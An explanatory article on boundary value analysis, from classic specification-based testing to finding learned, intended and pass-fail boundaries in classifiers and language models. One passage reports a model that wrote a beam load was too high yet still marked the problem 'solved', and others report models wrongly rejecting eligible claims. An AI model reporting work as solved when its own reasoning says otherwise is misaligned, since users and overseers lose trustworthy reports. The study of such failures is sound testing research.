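# Boundary value analysis for learned models that have no specified decision boundaries

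## How boundary value analysis chooses tests from a specification

Boundary value analysis (BVA) is a technique for choosing test inputs for a program. The specification, which states what the program should do, divides the possible inputs into ranges, and the tester picks inputs at the edges of those ranges. If a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, a tester using BVA tries £49.99 and £50.00 before £20 or £300. Programmers often put an edge slightly in the wrong place, and an input far from it will not reveal the mistake.

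An equivalence partition is a set of inputs that the program should treat the same way. In the shop, orders below £50 form one partition and orders of £50 or more another. An oracle is whatever the tester uses to find the correct output for an input. It can be the specification, a person, or a second program that does the same job. BVA produces only a list of inputs. In boundary value testing (BVT), the tester runs the program on that list and uses the oracle to check that the program's behaviour changes where it should.

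Testers also need to choose tests for programs whose rules nobody wrote down. A classifier learns from examples, usually labelled by people, to assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. Many classifiers compute a probability for every class and output the most probable one; its probability is the classifier's confidence. A language model produces text in small fragments and usually draws each one at random from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt may get an acceptable answer on one run and an unacceptable one on the next. Both kinds of model change their output somewhere as the input changes, but no document states where. How much of BVA still works without that document depends on what testers use BVA for, which is easiest to see in ordinary programs.

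### The login example, step by step

The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), a body that certifies software testers, teaches BVA in its foundation syllabus. In *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, Hamburg and Roman apply it in six steps to a registration form whose login field accepts names of at least 6 and at most 15 characters.

1. The tester identifies the quantity to vary. Here it is the length of the login, which can be 0, 1, 2 and so on without limit.
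2. The tester divides the lengths into partitions: 0 to 5 (too short), 6 to 15 (valid), and 16 or more (too long).
3. The tester reads off the smallest and largest member of each partition. These boundary values are 0 and 5, then 6 and 15, then 16 alone, because the last partition has no maximum.
4. For each boundary value the tester lists the lengths to try. In 2-value BVA these are the boundary value and its nearest neighbour in the adjacent partition. In 3-value BVA they are the boundary value and the neighbours on both sides.
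5. The tester merges the lists, which overlap. The 2-value version leaves five lengths: 0, 5, 6, 15 and 16. The 3-value version leaves ten: 0, 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 14, 15, 16 and 17.
6. The tester writes an actual login for each length, with the expected result. "Abcde" should bring a rejection and "John99" an acceptance.

Testers use these particular lengths because programmers typically put a boundary above or below its intended position, or leave it out. Hamburg and Roman go through every wrong comparison operator for the login's lower limit. A programmer can correctly express "too short" as length ≤ 5 or as length < 6. Each version has five wrong variants, which makes ten faulty programs.

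| Faulty condition for "too short" | Exposed by 5 or 6? | Exposed by 4 or 7? |
|---|---|---|
| length < 5 | 5 | neither |
| length = 5 | neither | 4 |
| length ≠ 5 | both | 7 |
| length ≥ 5 | 6 | both |
| length > 5 | both | both |
| length ≤ 6 | 6 | neither |
| length = 6 | both | 4 |
| length ≠ 6 | neither | 7 |
| length ≥ 6 | both | both |
| length > 6 | 5 | both |

Inputs 5 and 6 expose eight of the ten faulty conditions. They miss "length = 5", which rejects five-character logins but accepts shorter ones, and "length ≠ 6", which accepts six-character logins but rejects all others as too short. Both conditions give the right result at 5 and 6, but the first is wrong at 4 and the second at 7, so the tests that 3-value BVA adds at those lengths catch them. Lengths 4 and 7 would not be enough alone, because only 5 and 6 expose the classic off-by-one errors "length < 5" and "length ≤ 6".

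In the full login example, the version with fewer tests does better than eight out of ten. Its five tests include an empty login, which "length = 5" wrongly accepts, and a login of 15 characters, which "length ≠ 6" wrongly rejects. It can still miss these faults where a border has no other border nearby to supply such tests. Hamburg and Roman base the choice between the two versions on the level of risk.

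### Boundaries that depend on several inputs

Many boundaries depend on a combination of inputs, unlike a limit on the length of a login. *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu et al., 1997) gives the example of a company that sells product X at £5 and product Y at £10. An order worth more than £200 earns a 5% discount, an order worth more than £1,000 earns 20%, and an order of more than thirty Xs earns a further 10%. The program rounds the final price down to whole pounds. If x is the number of Xs ordered and y is the number of Ys, the £200 threshold is the sloping line 5x + 10y = 200. No single value of x or y marks this boundary, so the tester can't take a minimum or maximum for either one from the specification.

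White and Cohen (1980), in *A Domain Strategy for Computer Program Testing*, dealt with such cases by placing test points on and near the line. An ON point lies on this border, and an OFF point lies a small distance away, on the side that does not include the border. With two inputs and a straight border, the tester uses two ON points and an OFF point between them. For the £200 threshold, the ON points could be an order of 20 Ys and an order of 30 Xs with 5 Ys, each worth exactly £200 and earning no discount. The OFF point could be 15 Xs with 13 Ys, worth £205, which the discount and rounding reduce to £194.

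Three possible mistakes show why the tester needs all three orders. If the programmer typed 250 instead of 200, the £205 order would lose its discount. If the programmer typed 150, both £200 orders would wrongly get one. If the programmer counted each X as £6 when checking the threshold, the border would tilt but still pass through the order of 20 Ys. That order would still have the right price and the £205 order would still get its discount, so only the order of 30 Xs and 5 Ys, now counted as £230, would reveal the mistake.

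Chandrasekaran, White and Buttelmann (1983), in *Theoretical Foundations of Software Technology*, reprint a later account of the strategy that includes the geometric argument behind it. If all three outputs are correct, the correct border must cross both of the short segments that join the OFF point to the ON points. As the tester moves the OFF point closer to the border under test, the segments also move closer to it, and any undetected error must be smaller than the chosen distance, ε. White and Cohen took the border from the program's code and asked whether the correct border could lie elsewhere. The argument also works for a border that comes from a specification.

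Two points determine a line, three determine a plane, and N suitably spread points determine a flat border in a space of N inputs. The tester therefore needs N ON points and one OFF point for each border. A region with P borders takes at most P(N + 1) tests, or P(N + 3) where some conditions require two quantities to be equal or to differ. The number of tests per border grows only linearly with the number of inputs, so an inequality border needs 11 tests with ten inputs and 101 with a hundred. The number of regions is a much bigger problem. White and Cohen counted one region for every path through the code, and the number of paths grows combinatorially and may be infinite. White later judged the total testing effort unacceptable for any practical program.

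In 1994, Jeng and Weyuker introduced a rule that needs fewer tests. As Zhao, Lyu and Min describe it in *Domain Testing Based on Character String Predicate*, an inequality needs one ON point and one OFF point, as close together as possible, however many inputs there are. An equality needs one ON point and two OFF points. An inequality border in a hundred inputs therefore needs two tests instead of 101. However, two tests can miss a fault. On the tilted border, a pair at 20 Ys, with and without one extra X, gives two correct outputs because it sits exactly where the wrong line crosses the right one, although a pair anywhere else on that line would have caught the fault.

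The N + 1 count depends on six assumptions:

- The border is straight, and so is the correct one. Curved borders may need an inordinate number of points.
- Each border comes from a single comparison.
- The inputs vary continuously, so that an OFF point can be as close as the tester likes.
- The programmer has not left a condition out.
- Neighbouring regions compute different functions.
- No test point gives the right output by accident.

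The assumption about missing conditions matters most when testers take the borders from the code, because they can't place points around a border that the programmer forgot. Testers who work from the specification can still test that border, because the specification includes it.

### When a wrong program gives the right output

Testers call it coincidental correctness when a program handles an input by the wrong rule and still produces the expected output. Hierons, in *Avoiding Coincidental Correctness in Boundary Value Analysis*, shows how easily BVA itself can lead to it. For example, a utility charges fixed unit prices for water and electricity, and takes 20% off the electricity charge for any customer who buys at least b units of water. To test the boundary, a tester might try a customer who buys b units of water and no electricity. That customer qualifies for the discount but has no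 electricity charge to reduce. The bill is the same with or without the discount, so the test would pass even if the programmer had put the threshold at twice b.

The remedy is to choose test inputs that can expose a misplaced boundary. Suppose the specification places input x in partition i, where the correct output is fᵢ(x), but a misplaced boundary makes the program apply the neighbouring rule fⱼ. The test can reveal the fault only if fᵢ(x) ≠ fⱼ(x). Hierons calls such an input distinguishing. In the utility example, the condition is that the customer buys some electricity, so the tester should use two customers who both buy plenty of it, one just below b and one at b.

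A test point can also be too close to the boundary to reveal a fault. Hamburg and Roman describe a bank that charges 1% of each trade, with a minimum of €1, and rounds the fee to the nearest cent. The fee switches from the minimum to 1% at €100, but trades of €100.00 and €100.01 cost €1.00 under either rule. The two rules give different fees only for trades of €99.49 or less and €100.50 or more. Hamburg and Roman therefore advise testers to treat the trades in between as a separate partition and to test at its edges. A program that wrongly keeps the minimum fee up to €101 passes the tests at €100.00 and €100.01 but fails the one at €100.50.

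Randomness makes the trade-off steeper. Hierons imagines a shooting game in which a shot that lands at distance z from the centre of a target destroys it with probability (1 − |z|)⁴, and a shot beyond distance 1 always misses. To confirm the boundary at 1, a tester must see at least one hit just inside it, which takes an average of 16 shots at distance 0.5 and 10,000 at distance 0.9. A miss is possible under both the rule for shots inside the boundary and the rule for shots beyond it, so Hierons classes it as "inconclusive" rather than as a pass or fail. For any program with random output, a test closer to the boundary may locate it more precisely but require far more runs.

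### Whether boundary tests find more faults

The best direct evidence for BVA comes from Reid (1997), *An Empirical Analysis of Equivalence Partitioning, Boundary Value Analysis and Random Testing*, which studied about 20,000 lines of operational avionics code written in Ada, whose real faults were known from problem reports. For each faulty module, Reid worked out every set of inputs that would satisfy the technique and every input that would make the module fail. The overlap between them gives the probability that a tester who follows the technique would detect the fault. This result doesn't depend on who the testers are or which inputs they happen to pick, unlike the results of most such experiments, which give testers a technique and count the faults they find.

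In Reid's thesis, *Software Component Testing* (1997), BVA detected a fault with an average probability of 0.79, against 0.33 for equivalence partitioning, which takes inputs from each partition without regard to its edges. BVA used more tests per module (13.6 against 7.6), but this cannot explain the gap, because random testing needed only eight inputs per module to match equivalence partitioning and about 50,000 to match BVA. This would be expected if many of the faults affected only a narrow range of inputs. For example, a program that checks "length < 5" instead of "length ≤ 5" fails only when the length is 5, and random testing may take a very long time to try that length.

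Reid later dropped three faults from the analysis. The developers' own tests should have caught them, but wrong values in the test set-up had hidden them. Without these faults, BVA scored 0.75 and partitioning 0.16. The study covers a single system. Its developers had already tested every module until each branch had run, so the figures measure what BVA adds to that earlier testing. Reid did not measure how much effort each technique takes to apply, and BVA would have missed some faults whichever inputs the tester chose.

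An earlier result seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) compared partition testing with random testing in a mathematical model. If a program fails on a share θ of its inputs, n random tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. If the tester instead runs nᵢ tests in each partition i, where the share of failing inputs is θᵢ, the probability is 1 − ∏(1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ. Hamlet and Taylor tried many mixtures of failure rates across the partitions, using the same total number of tests for both methods. Partition testing did better, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective across the variations on their basic model.

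Hamlet and Taylor then looked for conditions under which partitions do help. The benefit depended mainly on whether the partitions directed extra tests to places where failures were likely. Making the inputs within a partition more alike, which is the usual aim, barely mattered. In one simulation, most partitions were small regions that random inputs seldom reached. Partition testing was clearly better when each of these regions had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input, but random testing was significantly better when the chance was 0.1%. They therefore proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code written by the least experienced programmer, code with a history of failure, and code that changed late in the design.

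The two studies fit together well, although Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto cite them as conflicting evidence in *Automated black-box boundary value detection*. Hamlet and Taylor modelled tests drawn evenly from inside each partition. Reid's equivalence partitioning chose tests in a similar way and did no better than eight random inputs, much as their model would predict. BVA is a form of suspicion testing, because it puts tests at the edges of partitions, where programmers are known to make mistakes. Its advantage in the avionics system therefore depended on how people write code, and may not carry over to software whose faults arise in other ways.

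When a program passes all its boundary tests, that is good evidence about the boundaries but very little evidence about overall reliability. According to Hamlet and Taylor, one successful test in each of 100 partitions supports high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses. To be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 4.6 million successful tests on random inputs that resemble ordinary use.

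### What the technique relies on

BVA needs four things, and the first is inputs that the tester can put in order. Without an order, the tester cannot identify the nearest value on the other side of a boundary. Hierons would ideally also have a measure of distance between inputs. Numbers have both. Zhu and colleagues point out that BVA does not extend easily to software such as compilers, whose inputs are not numbers. Zhao and colleagues handled text by converting each string of characters into a whole number, so that "192" and "193" are one apart. This distance reflects how a program compares strings, so two sentences with almost the same meaning could be very far apart.

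The second is a stated boundary. Even for ordinary programs, this is harder to establish than the login example suggests. Dobslaw and colleagues observe that there is no clear and objective method for deriving partitions from a specification, and that Glenford Myers, who described BVA in 1979, already thought it hard to reduce to step-by-step instructions. Where nobody has stated the boundary, people can sometimes supply it by writing pairs of inputs that fall on either side, or a search can look for it by running the program.

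Third, the tester needs a reason to expect faults at the boundary. For hand-written code, the reason is that programmers sometimes type < instead of ≤. No programmer writes the comparisons that set a trained model's boundaries, so any claim that its faults cluster near them needs separate evidence.

The last requirement is an oracle. White and Cohen assumed one that can always tell whether an output is correct, even if it doesn't know what the correct output would have been. In practice the oracle is usually a person, and White counted the time people spend examining test results as a major part of the high cost of software. Hamlet and Taylor found mechanical oracles only in unusual cases, such as an old system awaiting replacement, or an encoder and decoder that should together return the original message. BVA reduces the time spent on checking because it requires few judgements. A person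 can check 14 outputs per module in an afternoon, but not the 50,000 that random testing would have needed to do as well.

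## What counts as a boundary, and as a failure, in a learned model

Without a specification, a tester first has to decide which of several kinds of boundary to look for. The tester needs an oracle to find some kinds but not others.

Take a lender whose model approves or refuses each applicant on the basis of a credit score from 300 to 850. Four boundaries matter:

| Boundary | What changes across it | What a tester needs to find it |
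|---|---|---|
| Intended boundary | the correct output, whether or not anyone has written the rule down | an oracle |
| Learned boundary | the model's own output | the model |
| Pass-fail boundary | whether the model's output is correct | the model and an oracle |
| Edge of the validity domain | whether people expect the system to work on the input at all | a judgement about the input |

### Finding a boundary and judging it

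The learned boundary is the easiest to find, because the tester only has to run the model and see where its output changes. The usual evidence is a boundary pair, two very similar inputs that receive different outputs. *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu and Bayley, 2021) defines such a pair exactly. For a classifier P and a chosen tolerance δ, inputs a and b mark a border if P(a) ≠ P(b) and the distance between them is at most δ.

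That definition doesn't refer to the correct answer. *Automated Boundary Identification for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Dobslaw and Feldt, 2024) describes its search for such pairs as agnostic about whether the predictions are right. A pair can show that a lending model switches from refusal to approval between 611 and 612, but someone who knows how the lender should decide has to judge whether it should switch there.

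*Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (Dobslaw, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Feldt, 2020) draws a similar distinction for ordinary software. The actual boundary is where the program's behaviour changes, and the expected boundary is where it should change according to the specification or a tester's analysis. Boundary value testing compares the two. In a trained model, the actual boundary is the learned one, while an expected boundary is somebody's best account of the intended one, and that account can be wrong.

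Dobslaw and colleagues give the example of the date library in the programming language Julia, which declares a latest possible date in a year numbered about 252 trillion. They stepped forward from that date one day at a time and compared each output with the next, looking for an unusually large program derivative, which is the difference between two outputs divided by the difference between their inputs. They found none at the declared maximum. The library kept producing sensible dates for another 280 days, and on the 281st it printed nonsense with a negative year.

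The search needed no oracle, but it could not show whether the library had a bug or the declared maximum was wrong, and the researchers had not yet asked the developers. They had the same problem in *Automated black-box boundary value detection*. None of the programs they searched had a formal specification, so they could inspect the boundary pairs by hand but could not formally judge whether any showed a real fault. With a trained model, too, a mismatch may mean that the tester's expectation is wrong.

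In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) look for the pass-fail boundary directly. Their "frontier of behaviours" consists of pairs of similar inputs where the system handles one correctly and the other incorrectly. For a classifier of handwritten digits, a pair might be two slightly different drawings of a 5, one of which the classifier reads as a 6. The pair belongs to the frontier only if the misread drawing still counts as a 5, which an oracle must decide.

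Some systems succeed on one run and fail on the next under the same conditions. For these systems, the pass-fail boundary is where the success rate drops. *WorldFailBench* (2026), a benchmark that covers failures in robot control, measures the difference in a robot's success rate between two nearby conditions that differ in position, orientation or size.

The edge of the validity domain matters because a trained network returns an output for any numbers it receives. The lending model would approve or refuse even an applicant with a score of 2,000. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) defines the validity domain as the part of the input space in which people expect the system to operate. Riccio and Tonella count a pass-fail boundary against a system only if it falls inside that domain. If a digit classifier misclassifies a 5 only once the drawing is unrecognisable, the mistake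 is no reason to distrust the classifier.

For ordinary programs, Hamburg and Roman separate impossible inputs, which need no specified behaviour, from invalid ones, which the program should reject in a specified way. If no one can ever enter a score of 2,000 into the lender's model, its output for that score doesn't matter. But if clerks do mistype scores, the correct output for 2,000 is a rejection, and the limit at 850 becomes an intended boundary. *Finding a boundary between valid and invalid regions of the input space* (Marculescu and Feldt, 2018) recommends testing this kind of boundary in its own right, because people at different stages of development often disagree about which inputs are valid.

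### Where failures begin and end

A failure is an input in the validity domain for which the model's output differs from the correct one. A failure region is a connected set of such inputs. Its edge consists of pieces of learned or intended boundary, except where the region reaches the edge of the validity domain.

If a model is wrong on an input a and right on a neighbouring input b, then the model's output, the correct output, or both must change between a and b. Let L be the model's output and C the correct output, so that L(a) ≠ C(a) and L(b) = C(b). If neither output changed, then L(a) = L(b) = C(b) = C(a), which contradicts the assumption that the model is wrong on a.

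With only two possible outputs, the model switches between right and wrong exactly where either its output or the correct output changes, but not both. If both change at the same place, the model stays right or stays wrong. With more than two classes, a learned boundary can also separate two wrong answers, as when a classifier misreads some 5s as 6 and others as 8.

Suppose the correct lending policy is to approve every score from 600 up, except 750 to 760, which matches a known fraud pattern. The trained model approves every score from 612 up, except 680 to 683, which it wrongly refuses.

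| Scores | Correct decision | Model's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300–599 | refuse | refuse | correct |
| 600–611 | approve | refuse | fails: misplaced boundary |
| 612–679 | approve | approve | correct |
| 680–683 | approve | refuse | fails: added boundary |
| 684–749 | approve | approve | correct |
| 750–760 | refuse | approve | fails: omitted boundary |
| 761–850 | approve | approve | correct |

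The model fails on 27 of the 551 possible scores. The misplaced boundary creates a failure region that runs from the intended boundary, between 599 and 600, to the learned boundary, between 611 and 612. The stray refusal has a learned boundary at both ends, because the correct decision does not change near 680. The fraud band has an intended boundary at both ends but no learned boundary at either, because the model approves every score in the band and on either side of it.

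A tester can search the model for changes of output, for example by bisection, which repeatedly halves the gap between a refused score and an approved one. A thorough search finds three pairs: 611 and 612, 679 and 680, and 683 and 684. An oracle then shows that the model should have approved 611, 680 and 683. This kind of search won't reveal the fraud band, because the model's output doesn't change there.

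BVA with a specification would test both sides of each stated boundary, at 599, 600, 749, 750, 760 and 761. The model fails at 600, 750 and 760, so these tests expose both the misplaced boundary and the omitted one. They miss the stray refusal of scores from 680 to 683, because the specification has no boundary near those scores. Added boundaries are not among the typical programming defects that Hamburg and Roman describe, and a programmer is unlikely to write such a rule by accident.

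Zhu and Bayley write that a machine learning model's errors must occur around the borders between classes. That is true if the borders include the intended ones, but not if they are only the model's own, which are the ones their method finds. For example, the model fails at a score of 755, more than 70 points from the nearest learned boundary.

Without a specification, a tester needs some other lead to find an omitted boundary, such as a complaint or a lucky random test. Once one failing input is known, the boundary is easier to find. In *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) start from such an input and look for other failing inputs as close as possible to the edge of the failure region. Starting from a failing score of 755, such a search could work outwards to 750 and 760, although the tester would need an oracle for every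 score along the way.

### Why training might misplace a boundary

A learned model gets its boundaries from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts the model until its outputs agree with most of the labelled examples, so a boundary can end up in the wrong place if there are too few examples near it, if some labels are wrong, or if the model can match the labels by learning a distinction other than the intended one. Failures near boundaries are therefore plausible, but only measurement can show how common they are.

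Zhu and Bayley compared learned borders with true ones by sampling 5,000 random points from a hand-written classifier, whose borders they knew, and training several kinds of model on the results. The learned borders departed from the true ones in complicated ways, unlike the coding errors that earlier work on domain testing assumed. A learned border may be right in one place and wrong a little further along, so the few test points that White and Cohen used for a straight border may not be enough. The comparison covers only one artificial classifier, but its labels were all correct, so bad labels cannot explain the errors.

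#### Sparse data

Gaps in the data are a simpler explanation. If the closest training examples to the lending threshold are a refusal at 597 and an approval at 614, models that approve from 600 and from 612 fit them equally well. With 100 applicants scattered at random over the 551 scores, the gap around any given score averages about 11 points. *An efficient, accurate, and interpretable machine learning method* (2026), which concerns the probability that an engineered system fails, gives a general reason for such gaps. A boundary has fewer dimensions than the space around it, so many sampled points lie far from it and provide little information about its shape.

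Lenders also lack labels for the applicants they rejected, who fall on one side of the line the model has to draw. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that lenders train scoring models on applicants they previously accepted, because only those applicants have a known repayment record. Kozodoi and colleagues inferred labels for some of the rejected applicants, and found that this had only modest potential to improve the models. They studied the performance of credit scores, so the result doesn't show how far a cut-off moves when those labels are missing.

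If the data don't determine exactly where a boundary lies, equally good models should sometimes disagree. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) reports real datasets on which competing models give wildly conflicting predictions. When two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so at least one has a misplaced, extra or missing boundary. The amount of disagreement varies. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that similarly accurate models for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend agreed far more often than in the theoretical worst case.

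Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared the learned regions. They trained image classifiers several times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a different random starting point each time. They then chose sets of three photographs and ran the classifiers on 2,500 mixtures of each set. Two classifiers of the same design agreed on 67% to 87% of the mixtures, depending on the design and training method.

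When ResNet-18, a common design, was trained with a standard method, separate runs agreed on 84% of the mixtures, and the model classified 95% of unseen photographs correctly. Two models that are each right on 95% of photographs must agree on at least 90% of them, so the runs differed more on the mixtures than on real photographs. A mixture of an aeroplane and a frog may have no correct label, so a disagreement about it need not be a failure. The experiment is good evidence that chance affects where a boundary lies, but weaker evidence that this causes mistakes on inputs anyone cares about.

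#### Wrong labels

A wrong label in the training data can add a boundary. For example, if an applicant with a score of 681 deserved approval but was labelled as refused, a flexible model can fit that label by refusing applicants in a small range of scores around 681, such as 680 to 683.

Somepalli and colleagues produced regions like this by giving 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images random wrong labels. A network only just large enough to fit the training data split the space into many small fragments, which changed from one training run to the next. A network of the standard size had smoother boundaries, with mislabelled images in the middle of their own regions of the wrong class. Those regions were not the main source of error on new photographs. As the networks grew beyond the size that just fitted the data, the regions around mislabelled images expanded, but the error still fell because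 unnecessary fragments elsewhere were disappearing.

Even a small region where the model is wrong can matter, because many correctly classified inputs may lie close to it. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) presents theory and experiments in which networks that fit wrong labels remain accurate on ordinary test data but become vulnerable to tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* proves that wrong labels and this vulnerability are related for any data distribution.

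Wrong labels also affect boundaries that belong in the model. In *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021), a small network trained with 20% of its labels wrong was less certain around its decision boundary than the same network trained on clean labels. *Improving classifier decision boundaries using nearest neighbors* (2023) cites an earlier finding that even a little label noise can do harm when it falls mainly at the boundaries. Cases there are ambiguous, and human labellers probably make most of their mistakes on them.

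The evidence about wrong labels is the strongest of the three, but most of it comes from noise that researchers added themselves, which tends to be simpler than real label errors. *How benign is benign overfitting?* found real errors in both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (November 2026) used only synthetic errors, one simple type of network and two small image datasets. Its noise depended on an image's class and not on how hard the image was to label.

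#### The wrong distinction

Training can also leave a boundary out. According to *How benign is benign overfitting?*, standard training favours simple boundaries, even where more complex ones might be more robust. In the lending example, one threshold is simpler than a threshold with an exception. If applicants were spread evenly over the scores, a model that ignored the fraud band would lose only 2% of its accuracy. If the training data contained no applicants from the band, a developer could not measure any loss on those data. The research concerned small changes to images, so applying it to a missing exception in a lending rule is an inference.

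A spurious feature, one that accompanies the correct output in the training data without being the reason for it, leads to a similar result. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) describes a system that answers yes or no, or defers when the evidence is insufficient. In some cases, shared words were a misleading cue to whether one statement supports another. The developers added training examples with negation, changed numbers and misleading overlap, and concluded that extra data helps most when it targets the boundary that is failing. They drew this lesson from building one system, without a controlled comparison, so the evidence for spurious features is much weaker than the evidence for wrong labels.

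For example, "The bank approved the loan" and "The bank never approved the loan" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. A model that relied on shared words would treat both as support for the claim that the bank approved the loan. A tester who looked only for changes in the model's output would miss this failure, because the correct answer changes between the two inputs but the model's answer does not.

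## Testing the boundaries people can state, as rules or paired examples

A tester can often find a boundary missing from the model's specification by asking people where the correct answer changes. People may have written the boundary down elsewhere, as an age limit, a spending cap or a maximum file size, or they may only be able to illustrate it with two similar examples that need different answers. The tester can use either the rule or the examples to write tests before running the model.

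Companies often put their policies, including written limits, in the prompt that precedes each conversation with a language model. BVA applies to these limits almost unchanged. But the model doesn't run the policy as code, so it can apply a limit correctly to one request and incorrectly to the next.

### A 30-day refund limit

Suppose a shop's assistant may refund purchases up to 30 days old, counted in whole days. The ISTQB procedure gives two partitions: 0 to 30 days (refund) and 31 days or more (no refund). The boundary values are 0, 30 and 31, and these three ages also make up the 2-value test set. The 3-value version adds their neighbours 1, 29 and 32. If today is 1 December, the tests are:

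| Age in days | Purchase date | Correct decision | Version of BVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 December | refund | both |
| 1 | 30 November | refund | 3-value |
| 29 | 2 November | refund | 3-value |
| 30 | 1 November | refund | both |
| 31 | 31 October | no refund | both |
| 32 | 30 October | no refund | 3-value |

A language model needs more than the six runs that would be enough for a conventional program, partly because customers describe the same purchase in different ways. If a customer gives a date, the assistant has to count the days before it can compare them with 30. The tester should try each age both as a number ("31 days ago") and as a date ("on 31 October") to see which step fails. Some of the dates should fall around the end of February, because a purchase made on 1 February is 30 days old on 3 March in most years but on 2 March in a leap year.

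Other changes of wording should not change the verdict. The customer might write "thirty-one", mention the date last, or plead for an exception. The shop might write its rule as "no refunds after 30 days". *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested such rewording on language models that judge whether content breaks a safety policy. When the researchers made the policy more lenient, at least 99% of the changed verdicts went in the right direction. But verdicts also changed when the new wording meant nearly the same thing. Putting the conditions for safe content first made three of the judges more likely to answer "safe".

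The tester also has to repeat each prompt, because an assistant that wrongly refunds a 31-day-old purchase on one run in five will pass a single test 80% of the time. After n correct answers in a row, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n. That limit is 14% after 20 correct answers and 1% after about 300. Testing three ages with five wordings and 20 repeats also takes 300 runs, but the 1% limit then applies to the average failure rate across all 15 prompts, not to each prompt.

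If the tester has to choose between adding wordings and adding repeats, more wordings are probably more useful. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on questions about Australian clinical rules. Two identical runs of one model agreed on 97.2% of answers. In a small check with 15 reworded questions, ten models gave consistent answers only 67% to 93% of the time.

Because the correct decisions are known in advance, a short program can check whether the assistant issued the refund. Using another language model as the judge adds a risk. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) reprints the instructions given to a judge in a test of long-term memory, including one to accept a day count that is off by one. That may be reasonable in a memory test, but a judge with that instruction would miss the error that the tests at 30 and 31 days are meant to catch.

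### How well language models apply a stated limit

Models rarely get simple comparisons wrong. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave three small open models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", with eight worked examples. The models answered 92.6% to 100% of prompts correctly, depending on the model and on which of six languages the prompt used.

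Limits inside longer rules are harder. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested language models on insurance and eligibility rules with several layers of exceptions. One insurance policy covers a certain kind of damage caused by a design defect only if the project is worth at least £500 million. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected a claim on a project worth exactly £500 million but correctly accepted the same claim at £800 million. Testing only in the middle of the partition, at £800 million, would have missed this mistake, which is the kind BVA is designed to find.

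By April, the same prompt and model name no longer produced the mistake. Boundary tests of a hosted model therefore need repeating after every update, including unannounced ones. Changing the prompt can move the boundary too. Simpson and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption separately when it applied the rules for certifying a spacecraft crew. The new instructions reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four but led to 20 wrongful approvals, some of them for applicants with 499 flight hours when the rules required 500.

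These results come from Aethis, which is developing a rule engine as an alternative to language models, and the researchers chose many of the cases because they were difficult. The study also shows that a model can do well on boundary cases but poorly overall. On a set of rules about English-language requirements, the small model GPT-5-nano got six of the seven boundary cases right but only 21 of the 43 cases overall. Most of its mistakes were wrongful rejections away from the boundaries.

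#### Knowing the limit and acting on it

A model can work out that an input is over a limit and still accept it. For *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. They used two independent methods to calculate the load or speed at which each design would fail, then set each problem's load or speed between 0.01% and 30% above or below that limit. Above the limit, one of the requested quantities has no valid value, so the model should report that it cannot solve the problem.

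Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs and none of the 70 possible ones. Claude Opus 5 rejected only one of the 20 impossible beams in the main set, and one it accepted carried 30% too much load. Poor arithmetic cannot explain this, because when Yang and Wang asked for the limits alone, even the least precise model's typical error was only 0.014%. In some replies, Opus 5 wrote that the load was too high but still marked the problem "solved". When asked only whether each design in a new set was feasible, it judged every one correctly.

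The tester therefore has to request a refund for a 31-day-old purchase and see what the refund assistant does, not just ask it "Is a 31-day-old purchase refundable?" Thavarasa and Sukumar found a similar separation inside their small models by copying internal activity from one prompt to another. Activity copied in a band of middle layers determined whether the model treated the number as greater than 5, while activity copied in later layers determined which word the model produced.

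The beams also show why a tester needs cases on both sides of a limit. GPT-6 Luna rejected 19 of the 20 impossible beams, but it also raised false alarms on 18 of the 38 possible designs in the main set.

Tests very close to the limit are harder to interpret. In one set of beam problems with closely spaced loads, Claude Fable 5.1 accepted all six loads that were 0.03% too high and rejected all six that were 0.1% too high. The model may have misplaced the boundary slightly, or it may have allowed for rounding in the given numbers. Yang and Wang note that they did not specify in the original problems whether those numbers were exact. A shop has the same difficulty with a purchase made 30 days and six hours ago, unless its policy defines how to count a day.

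#### Which limit is in force

Rules change, and a model may apply an old one. Epstein asked each of 142 questions with and without the text of the relevant rule. Without the text, the models scored between 51.5% and 92.7%. Supplying it corrected 86% of the failures. On one recently changed vaccine recommendation, all 28 models were wrong without the text, and 25 of them gave the earlier Australian rule. Some models still failed with the text. One rule included the words "unless there are exceptional circumstances", but 13 of the 28 models answered that no exception applied.

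The tester's copy of the rule can also be out of date. Epstein took the minimum length of one treatment from a 2017 review, but the official guideline had changed in 2020. Until Epstein corrected the benchmark, it marked 19 models wrong for giving the current answer.

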